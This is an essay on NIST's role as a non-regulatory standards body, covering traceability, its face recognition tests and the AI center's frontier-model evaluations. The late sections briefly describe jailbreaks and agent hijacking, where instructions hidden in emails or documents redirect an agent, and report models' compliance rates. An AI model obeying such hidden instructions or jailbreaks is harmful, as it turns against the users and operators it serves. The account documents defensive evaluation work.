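# NIST's non-regulatory model of measurement and standards, and what it offers AI institutes

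## What NIST is and what it can and cannot compel

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a laboratory agency in the US Department of Commerce. It maintains the country's measurement standards, calibrates instruments, sells reference samples, and publishes technical standards and guidance on subjects from fire safety to computer security. It was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988. Since 2023 it has also housed the US government's center for testing advanced AI. NIST is non-regulatory, which means it cannot license or fine companies or ban their products. Companies and governments in much of the world follow its work anyway, for reasons that go back to the problem Congress founded it to solve.

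### A bureau for industry

In 1900, Americans who made or used precision instruments had almost nowhere in the country to get them checked. The Treasury had a small Office of Standard Weights and Measures, but its staff could not test a thermometer below 0 or above 50 degrees Celsius, and they sent many of their own electrical instruments to Germany and England for verification, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*. Manufacturers did the same. An earlier chapter of NIST's official history reports that Germany's national laboratory, the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, used an American meter, the Weston, for its own precise measurements of current but refused to accept the manufacturer's calibration.

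Things were worse in the ordinary market. Electric light companies had agreed to call a lamp "2,000 candlepower" when by British or German standards it gave 400 to 500. Electrical firms kept suing one another for lack of recognized standards. In one test, only two of six brands of white lead deserved the name. As late as 1902, Brooklyn's surveyors recognized four legal lengths of the foot, and some strips of land escaped tax because two surveys made with different feet had left them out.

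The Treasury Secretary, Lyman Gage, asked Congress for a national laboratory in April 1900. The physicist Samuel Stratton drafted the bill and gathered endorsements from scientific societies, railroads, steelmakers and electrical manufacturers. The case was mostly commercial. Germany had opened its laboratory in 1887 and by 1900 led the world in dyes, optical glass and scientific instruments. Britain had followed in 1899. Gage's reasons did not include protecting shoppers from short weight, though the Bureau later took up that cause too. Joseph Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, thought that no such bureau should exist. The president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers telegraphed that it was a "national humiliation" for the country to have no standards of its own, and the bill passed.

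*An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901) provided for fourteen posts and $27,140 in salaries. The Bureau was to keep the national standards, build new ones where necessary, compare other people's standards with them, test measuring apparatus, determine physical constants and the properties of materials, and solve "problems which arise in connection with standards". It served the federal and state governments free and charged everyone else a fee. Congress gave it no enforcement power and left enforcement to the states.

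Stratton, who directed the Bureau for its first 21 years, had written the clause about "problems" himself and interpreted it broadly. He later estimated that the Bureau's functions covered about 99 percent of the field of research. In 1903 Congress moved the Bureau, almost as an afterthought, to the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The move mattered because the Bureau now answered to secretaries whose job was to promote business. By 1950, according to NIST's *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century*, the Bureau's scientists were studying radio waves and the corrosion of buried gas pipelines, and calibrating master clinical thermometers.

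The 1988 trade act, Public Law 100-418, renamed the Bureau NIST and widened its job. Congress, again worried about foreign competitors, wanted to keep the old measurement laboratory and add a body that would help American companies turn new science into products. The amended law, as NIST published it with changes up to 2010, lists helping industry develop technology and modernize manufacturing as NIST's first function and custody of the measurement standards as its second. The same law lets NIST enter joint research agreements and accept visiting researchers, equipment and cash from industry.

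### How a measurement carries authority

The Weston meter shows the problem a standards body exists to solve. A seller's measurement is of little use to a buyer who cannot check it. Metrologists, who study measurement, solve this with *traceability*. *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021) gives the definition NIST uses. A measurement result is traceable if written records connect it to a reference by an "unbroken chain of calibrations", in which each calibration adds to the result's uncertainty. Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with something better known and recording the difference. The uncertainty is the margin within which the true value probably lies.

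NIST illustrates the chain with an instrument company:

1. The company sends its best instrument, its reference standard, to NIST, which returns it with a report of the measurements and their uncertainty.
2. The company uses that reference to calibrate a second instrument, its working standard, for daily use.
3. It uses the working standard to calibrate the units that it sells.
4. After a suitable interval the customer sends the unit back for recalibration.

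The uncertainty grows at each step. If the errors at each step are independent, the squares of their uncertainties add, so the total uncertainty after three steps is u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²). Uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 units give a total of about 3.7. The customer's figure is therefore always less certain than NIST's, by an amount everyone can see.

Chemists measure the make-up of substances, so they need another kind of link. They buy samples of known composition, which NIST sells as *standard reference materials*. Each comes with a certificate that states the value, its uncertainty and the chain behind it. The material has to be uniform and stable enough for the value to hold for every buyer.

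Suppose a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water buys a certified sample containing 20.0 micrograms of lead per liter, with a standard uncertainty of 0.2. (The figures are invented and the arithmetic is simplified.) It measures the sample several times and gets an average of 21.2, with a standard uncertainty of 0.3. The combined uncertainty is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36, and a common rule of thumb treats a gap of up to twice that, 0.72, as noise. The gap here is 1.2, so the instrument reads 6 percent high, and the laboratory corrects later readings by multiplying them by 20.0/21.2.

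A household's tap water then reads 15.9, which the correction brings down to 15.0. The correction is uncertain by about 1.7 percent, or 0.26 micrograms. Combined with the scatter in the reading, this gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.4, and the laboratory reports 15.0 ± 0.8. If the legal limit is 15.5, the correction brings the water from above the limit to below it. But the margin runs up to 15.8, so this test cannot settle whether the water meets the limit, and the laboratory needs a more precise one. NIST recognizes in its policy that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for the job at hand.

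NIST plays a smaller role in traceability than the phrase "traceable to NIST" suggests. It vouches only for its own results. As Possolo and colleagues explain, using an instrument that NIST has calibrated does not by itself make a result traceable. The laboratory has to document its method and the whole chain of calibrations, and whoever relies on the result has to judge whether the claim of traceability is valid.

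The laboratory in the example bought the sample voluntarily, because a client, a rival or an opposing lawyer could check its figures against the same reference, and none of them controls that reference. The lamp companies of 1900 also shared a standard, but they had set it to suit themselves. NIST's authority comes from providing a reference that the parties don't control, and it depends on NIST measuring well and on people believing it has no stake in the result.

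### What the law allows

NIST has no general legal power over private firms. Its governing act is largely a list of services. NIST may assist, compare, test, advise and publish, and it may cooperate with industry on "voluntary consensus standards", which are specifications that interested parties agree on and that are not legally binding on their own. None of the listed functions lets it order a company to adopt a standard, allow an inspection or withdraw a product. The act does allow the Secretary of Commerce to make regulations on fees, on tolerances for standards that people submit for verification, and on whatever else is necessary to carry out the act. These rules apply to firms that bring their instruments to NIST, which the act does not require any firm to do.

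NIST's work involves compulsion in two cases. Federal agencies must follow Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which are NIST computer standards approved by the Secretary of Commerce, in their non-classified systems. After a building disaster, NIST's investigators can compel evidence, but they cannot make anyone adopt their recommendations.

NIST's independence rests more on custom than on law. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the act sets no fixed term. The director "shall report directly to the Secretary" of Commerce, who appoints the rest of the staff. The act grants NIST's main powers to the Secretary, "acting through the Director". A Secretary who wants to steer NIST's work therefore has the legal means. The outside check is a visiting committee, which can only review and recommend. In 1901 it had five members, and the first group included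 engineers from Bethlehem Steel and General Electric. By 2010 the law required fifteen members, at least ten of them from US industry.

### The AI center

NIST's unit for testing advanced AI has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced alongside its October 30, 2023 executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The institute remained in place after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

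On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a week earlier he had described the aim as a place where someone checks whether a model is safe, adding, "we're not going to regulate it."

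The unit took its third and current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after an executive order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried the new term by September 30. NIST's page for the center gives no date for the name change, but it had happened by October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name.

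NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's formal tasks. The center is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including whether they contain backdoors, and coordinates test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Abroad, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and work for US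 dominance of international standards. Apart from the new term for AI, the list closely follows the one from June 2025, parts of which SSTI reprinted.

In practice, the center tests AI models and writes guidance. MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 the center had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In December 2026 NIST was taking public comments on the center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the help an AI model gives a person beyond what they could do alone.

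The head of NIST is also the center's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the center formally reports through NIST to the Secretary of Commerce. Center officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The center has no more power over companies than the rest of NIST. It can ask a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, to hand over a model before release, but nothing in the center's list of tasks allows it to require this.

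What the center does have is the example of its parent, which has gained a following without such powers by several means:

- **Neutral testing.** NIST measures rival products, such as face recognition software, on the same terms and with data that the vendors have never seen.
- **Open competitions.** Cryptographers from any country can submit a design and attack everyone else's before NIST picks a standard.
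- **Drafting with industry.** NIST writes frameworks, organized lists of outcomes and practices, together with the companies that will use them.
- **Adoption by bodies with power.** Legislatures, regulators and large buyers write NIST's documents into laws, rules and contracts.
- **Disaster investigation.** NIST's engineers work out why a building failed and recommend changes to the codes that govern new ones.

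## How NIST tests face recognition software

NIST's comparison of face recognition programs is the clearest example of its neutral testing. From 1999 to 2023 it was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), according to slides by NIST's Patrick Grother posted online by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. NIST then split it in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers programs that determine whether two photos show the same person. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers programs that analyze face images in other ways, such as estimating a person's age or detecting whether someone has blended two faces into one passport photo.

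### How a test runs

A developer sends NIST a finished program that fits a published interface. NIST requires the developer to include everything the program needs to run. The program is compiled, so NIST can run it without seeing how the developer wrote or trained it. The developer signs the package with a private key to prove who sent it, and encrypts it so that only NIST can open it.

NIST then runs the program on its own computers against photographs the developer never sees. These come from government files, and NIST (2018) used a collection of 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the program stays as the developer submitted it and does not learn from the test photos. The matching and non-matching pairs should come in random order, so that the program cannot infer the answer from the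 sequence.

Taking part is free, and developers agree in advance that NIST may publish their results by name. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), the tests run continuously rather than as an annual contest, and on most tracks a developer may send a new version every four months. NIST updates the tables as results come in. Database search is the harder of the two recognition tests, and by 2019 NIST required developers to show high accuracy at comparing pairs of photos before entering it (NIST, 2019). NIST set a new minimum score for entry in October 2026, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026), published on the trade site Biometric Update.

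### What the error rates mean

A face recognition program turns each photo into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system's operator chooses a *threshold*, and any score at or above it counts as a match. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that score at or above the threshold. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that score below it.

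Suppose NIST tests a program on 10,000 pairs of photos in which both photos show the same person, and 20 pairs score below the threshold for a match. The false non-match rate is 0.2 percent. NIST also tests the program on 50 million pairs of photos of different people, and 50 pairs score above the threshold. The false match rate is one in a million. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches but increase false non-matches. A vendor who quoted only one rate could make almost any program look excellent, so NIST reports both.

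In *one-to-one verification*, the program compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person. Phone unlocking and passport gates use this. In a *one-to-many search*, the program compares one photo with every face in a database. Searching is much harder because each face in the database is another chance of a false match.

Take the program above, with its false match rate of one in a million, and search a database of a million people for someone who is not in it. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1. The chance of getting at least one is

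1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million, and the higher threshold would miss more of the people who really are in the database.

Small databases also produce false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a casino that keeps photos of 500 known cheats and uses a program with the same one-in-a-million rate. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff should expect five false alarms daily.

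The formula assumes that a search is a long series of independent comparisons. Some programs adjust their scores to the database or use an index to avoid most of the comparisons, and their false alarms stay roughly level as the database grows. NIST therefore tests searching separately rather than relying on calculations from the one-to-one results.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and a person reviews them. Every search therefore produces candidates, even if the suspect isn't in the database, and the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer. The same 2019 NIST report found that for at least 5 percent of images, the program often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one.

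### The 2019 demographic study

By 2019 many people believed that face recognition worked worse on women and on people with dark skin. Much of the evidence came from two MIT studies of programs that guess a person's sex from one photo, which is a different task from recognition. Grother and colleagues tested recognition by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US mugshots, visa photos, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

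Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with little history of long-distance immigration. They also kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, as real systems almost always do. Most academic studies had adjusted the threshold for each group, which hides differences in false matches.

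False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, whereas false non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the application photos, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rate.

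Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that the photos a developer trains on matter a good deal, though the study did not test causes. A few search algorithms also showed no detectable difference between groups in false matches, including one from the French company Idemia and one from NEC of Japan. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested.

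Differences of this size matter most in searches. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and a program with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. The example ignores matches between the sexes. A woman who is not in the database has about an 18 percent chance of a false match. For a man who is not in it, the chance is 0.8 percent, even though the database holds four times as many men.

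Grother and colleagues acknowledged that NIST's rankings influenced what developers worked on. NIST had been giving developers figures on group differences since 2017, but their main incentive in the tests was still to reduce false non-matches overall, because that rate decided their rank. NIST planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would also push developers to even out false match rates across groups, and it now publishes error rates by group for each algorithm.

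The gap in false alarms between demographic groups varies widely by algorithm. In NIST's explanation of the table, updated in December 2025, one search algorithm gave East Asian women about 200 times as many false alarms as East European women. Part of that gap arises because the test database holds over three times as many East Asian women. After adjusting for this, their false alarm rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of East European women. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, argued that the disparities were largely technical, citing recent improvements as evidence. The second algorithm supports this view, since it shows that a developer can make the gap much smaller. But not every developer has done so, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders,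 persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the differences remained.

### How far errors have fallen

Overall accuracy has improved. When NIST searched for people who were in the database, the software failed to find 5 percent of them in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. NIST credited the drop after 2014 to convolutional neural networks, which learn from large numbers of labeled photos to pick out visual features.

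Accuracy has since improved by fractions of a percent. In February 2023, Idemia's program correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Two years later, a program that ranked eleventh in its category put the right person first in 99.93 percent of searches comparing poor webcam images with 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The tests used different photos and databases, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

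In August 2026 Idemia said that its new program made over 40 percent fewer errors in identifying people from visa photos than the one it had submitted in 2025, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). The leading vendors are getting closer in accuracy. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported that vendors now compete on handling very large databases and recognizing faces in profile.

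### Why vendors take part

NIST does not pay vendors and cannot make them submit anything. Yet by March 2023 its one-to-one test had received 702 submissions from 255 providers, according to *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology about its own results. Vendors take part mainly because it helps them sell their products. ROC (2025) used its scores to present itself as the leading American supplier for border checks and "massive investigative searches." IDEMIA Public Security (2026) publicized its top results in a press release.

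Small firms may gain the most from NIST's tests, because a company without a reputation could hardly persuade buyers with a test it ran itself. Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in NIST's one-to-many search rankings in September 2026.

Vendors that stay out of the tests risk criticism from rivals. In 2020 the head of Rank One, as ROC was then called, wrote that several prominent vendors had not entered the one-to-one test for three years or more and that buyers should avoid them, Biometric Update reported. Developers also learn from the results table. A NIST scientist told AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology, that seeing a competitor do much better can send a developer "back to the drawing board."

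Government agencies are among those that use NIST's test results. US Customs and Border Protection supported a NIST study of face recognition for travelers, and its parent department supplied images. According to *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025), the NIST tests have helped to justify the use of face recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. Buyers can also require a good NIST score in their purchasing rules.

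### Objections

Canmetin and colleagues at Oxford think the test is not adequate for such uses. Most of NIST's photos are clear and well lit, but street cameras record people in sunglasses, in the rain or from the side. NIST's databases also hold at most about 12 million faces, while some systems search hundreds of millions. The researchers cite trials by the London police in which independent reviewers could confirm only 8 of 42 matches.

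That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If 34,000 people had walked past the cameras, 34 false alarms would be a rate of one in a thousand. Most alarms would still have been false, because so few of the passers-by were wanted. But the figure shows that a police force can learn little from a score of 99.9 percent about what its officers will face.

In reply to the criticism about image quality, NIST accepts that it does not hold every kind of bad photo. But the large group differences in false matches appeared in good portraits, so they do not depend on bad photos. For missed matches, NIST concedes that poor images make the results worse, and here I think the critics are right that the headline scores make the technology look better than it is. Grother and colleagues had already advised operators to measure their algorithm on their own images.

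Under NIST's terms, a submission need not be a commercial product, so a company could enter a special prototype and sell something else. It could also wait to submit until it had a version worth showing. Because NIST sequesters its test photos, a developer can't tune a program to those exact images, but can still tune it to mugshots in general. The four-month wait slows trial and error. NIST also publishes each search program's speed and memory use, which helps to expose a prototype too slow to sell but doesn't guarantee that a buyer installs the program NIST tested.

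The people in the test photos did not volunteer. They were under arrest, applying for visas or crossing a border, and NIST (2019) lists a database of child exploitation images among its test sets. NIST defends using the images by saying that agencies collected them for authorized travel, immigration or law enforcement purposes. That explains why the government has the photos, but it isn't consent to their use in tests. But volunteers would be a poor substitute. One laboratory study that Grother and colleagues cite had 363 volunteers, who make only about 66,000 different pairs, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

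Even a perfect test score would not settle whether anyone should use face recognition. In *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) argue that companies and legislators use misleading test scores to justify the technology's spread. Someone who objects to the police tracking people across a city has no reason to welcome more accurate tracking. NIST does not claim to settle this question. It states in its reports that naming a product is not an endorsement, though vendors advertise their rank and leave out this disclaimer. In its 2019 study, NIST also noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable.

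### What made it work

The test depends on a task that everyone defines the same way, which is to decide whether two photos show the same person. Each pair has one correct answer, so a vendor that scores poorly can't easily argue that NIST tested the wrong thing. General-purpose AI models have no single task like this, so they are much harder to rank.

NIST can also check algorithms' answers against the identity records that come with its photos, although the records contain mistakes and NIST has had to correct some labels. NIST (2021) found that faulty images, including pictures of tattoos, T-shirts and photos on walls, had affected every algorithm's miss rate. Such errors distort the rates more than the ranking, because every algorithm is tested on the same images.

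A company can also give NIST its face recognition program to test. NIST runs the program on its own machines without the developer's help, and can repeat the test on the same version at any time. This lets NIST test the software without seeing its source code or sharing the test photos with the developer.

Vendors submit their programs because buyers read the table of results, so a good rank brings in business and a missing one raises questions. If buyers stopped asking about the results, NIST would have no other way to keep vendors submitting.

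## Measuring frontier AI models

No single task is enough to rank general-purpose models, so the AI center tests each model on many tasks and reports the scores both separately and combined. Most of the tasks come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed collections of problems with a set method for grading the answers.

### What the center tests

The center's cyber tests range from puzzles to simulated break-ins. CTF-Archive contains 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak program and find a hidden string of text. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, presents 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, or *exploit*, and scores higher the more control it gains. In the longest test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines,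 in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

In biology, the center's July 2026 test measured whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail. It did not measure whether the answers are right, so it does not show how much help a model could give. The center's remit also includes chemical weapons, but none of the three assessments it published between May and July 2026 includes a score for them.

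Other tests attack the model itself. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. *Agent hijacking* targets an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as email to carry out tasks. NIST explains that the attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read, to make it do something harmful. To test for this, the center builds a mock office with invented emails, calendars and documents, hides instructions in them and records whether the agent follows them.

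The center also compares Chinese and American models on software, science and mathematics. It has measured their cost, their popularity and how often they repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

### One evaluation, step by step

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is CAISI's fullest account of its method. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

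The staff first chose nine benchmarks for cyber, software, science and mathematics. Most were public. The center built one, PortBench, and has not released it, so that developers can't train their models on it. In PortBench, a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

They then downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on the center's own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. To catch mistakes in the setup, they repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, and got matching scores.

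A model's score depends on how the tester asks, so testers looking for dangerous abilities try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called *elicitation*. For the mathematics questions, the center used a prompt from Z.ai that mainly specifies the answer format. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. For longer tasks, the staff ran the models as agents with the same software and the same budget of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They also tested versions of the American models without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only the developers can supply these versions, and they do so voluntarily.

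Software graded the model's responses by comparing short answers with the correct ones or by running the code the model wrote. In some tests, another AI model graded the response.

To combine the results, the center borrowed item response theory from school testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

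p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

Finally, the staff found the American model with the nearest score and noted its release date. Overall, GLM-5.2 scored similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. On cyber tasks, it scored similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which put it about four months behind.

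No public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. When the center used a program that keeps generating new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that contained no malicious wording.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The center's first big comparison of this kind came out in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. One American model matched V3.1's performance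 at 35 percent lower cost on average.

The gaps in security were much larger. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

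Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but the scores supported a narrower conclusion. CAISI (2025) later published a table of eight benchmarks that included the same DeepSeek models. V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight but beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six. A company that wanted to run a model on its own machines could therefore have had good reason to choose DeepSeek for most of these tasks, if it could deal with the security problems.

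The next DeepSeek evaluation, in May 2026, was drier in tone. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
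| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, which means its odds of success are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

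DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The table shows how both sides could have reported their results honestly. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within a point on a fifth. It fell far behind on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report included.

The center's finding on price had changed in DeepSeek's favor. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of the seven benchmarks compared. The center reported this prominently, which is some evidence that it was not simply trying to make American models look better.

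### Disputes over design

The eight-month figure depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. The center gives each subject equal weight, so among these nine benchmarks ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, counts for as much as all three mathematics tests together. Two months later, the 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score included no test of abstract reasoning. That change may account for part of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six. The center defends the DeepSeek result by saying that it committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them for their results. That rules out cherry-picking, but someone still had to choose the benchmarks and their weights.

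Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a smaller gap. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The result covers only cyber skills, so it does not contradict the center's broader figure. AISI cautioned that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps by closed ones.

A harder problem with the security comparisons is that, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models ran without any added filters. The center explained that people who download an open model get it without filters, and warned that results from the Chinese companies' own online services might differ. The comparison is fair for a business deciding what to install, but it is a poor guide to which company trained the safer model because it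 compares finished services with bare models.

Readers also cannot check some of the comparisons. In July 2026 the center and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent on the exploit test, while top American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

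NIST treats all vendors alike in its face recognition tables, but the evaluations the center published from September 2025 to July 2026 all assessed Chinese models, using American ones for comparison. The center kept publishing them after a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that it had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to regard this as neutral testing, even if every number is right.

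### How sure is a score?

The center has been documenting its methods for others to use. In January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes such tests as unable to meet every evaluation goal but suited to organizations short of time or expertise. In February the center and its counterparts from nine other governments published a list of agreed practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

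A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. People usually want to know the generalized accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 402 of 600 questions correctly, a score of 67 percent. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, and success on one has no bearing on the others, the standard error is

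√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019.

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.8 points, so the model's generalized accuracy probably lies between 63.2 and 70.8 percent. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

Now suppose a second model gets 420 right, or 70 percent. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would be about 5.3 points, and a lead of 3 points could easily be luck. But they answered the same questions, so what matters is where they disagree. Say the second model alone was right on 39 questions and the first alone on 21. The margin on the difference is then

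1.96 × √(60 − 18²/600) / 600 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points, and the lead looks real. Anyone who wants to make this calculation needs the results question by question, which a table of percentages doesn't give.

NIST's *New Report* describes a more elaborate method, which estimates the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each model. The researchers tried it on 22 models and found that the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with which questions were hard for the models. They also compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about simple tables, the models tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time. On logic problems, they were less consistent across attempts. The average scores don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who has to rely on a single attempt. Princeton University's *Comment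 on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pressed the center on a related subject, the reliability of AI agents.

The margin of 3.8 points covers only the luck of which questions were in the test. Several other sources of error can be larger:

- **Prompting.** The change of prompt that moved GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent would not appear in the margin at all.
- **Tools and budget.** The center's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. It puts this down to differences in instructions, agent software and token limits.
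- **Leaked questions.** If a model saw the answers in training, its score is too high, however many questions there are. DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench and 16 behind on the unpublished PortBench. Leaks could explain some of that, but the two benchmarks also test different skills.
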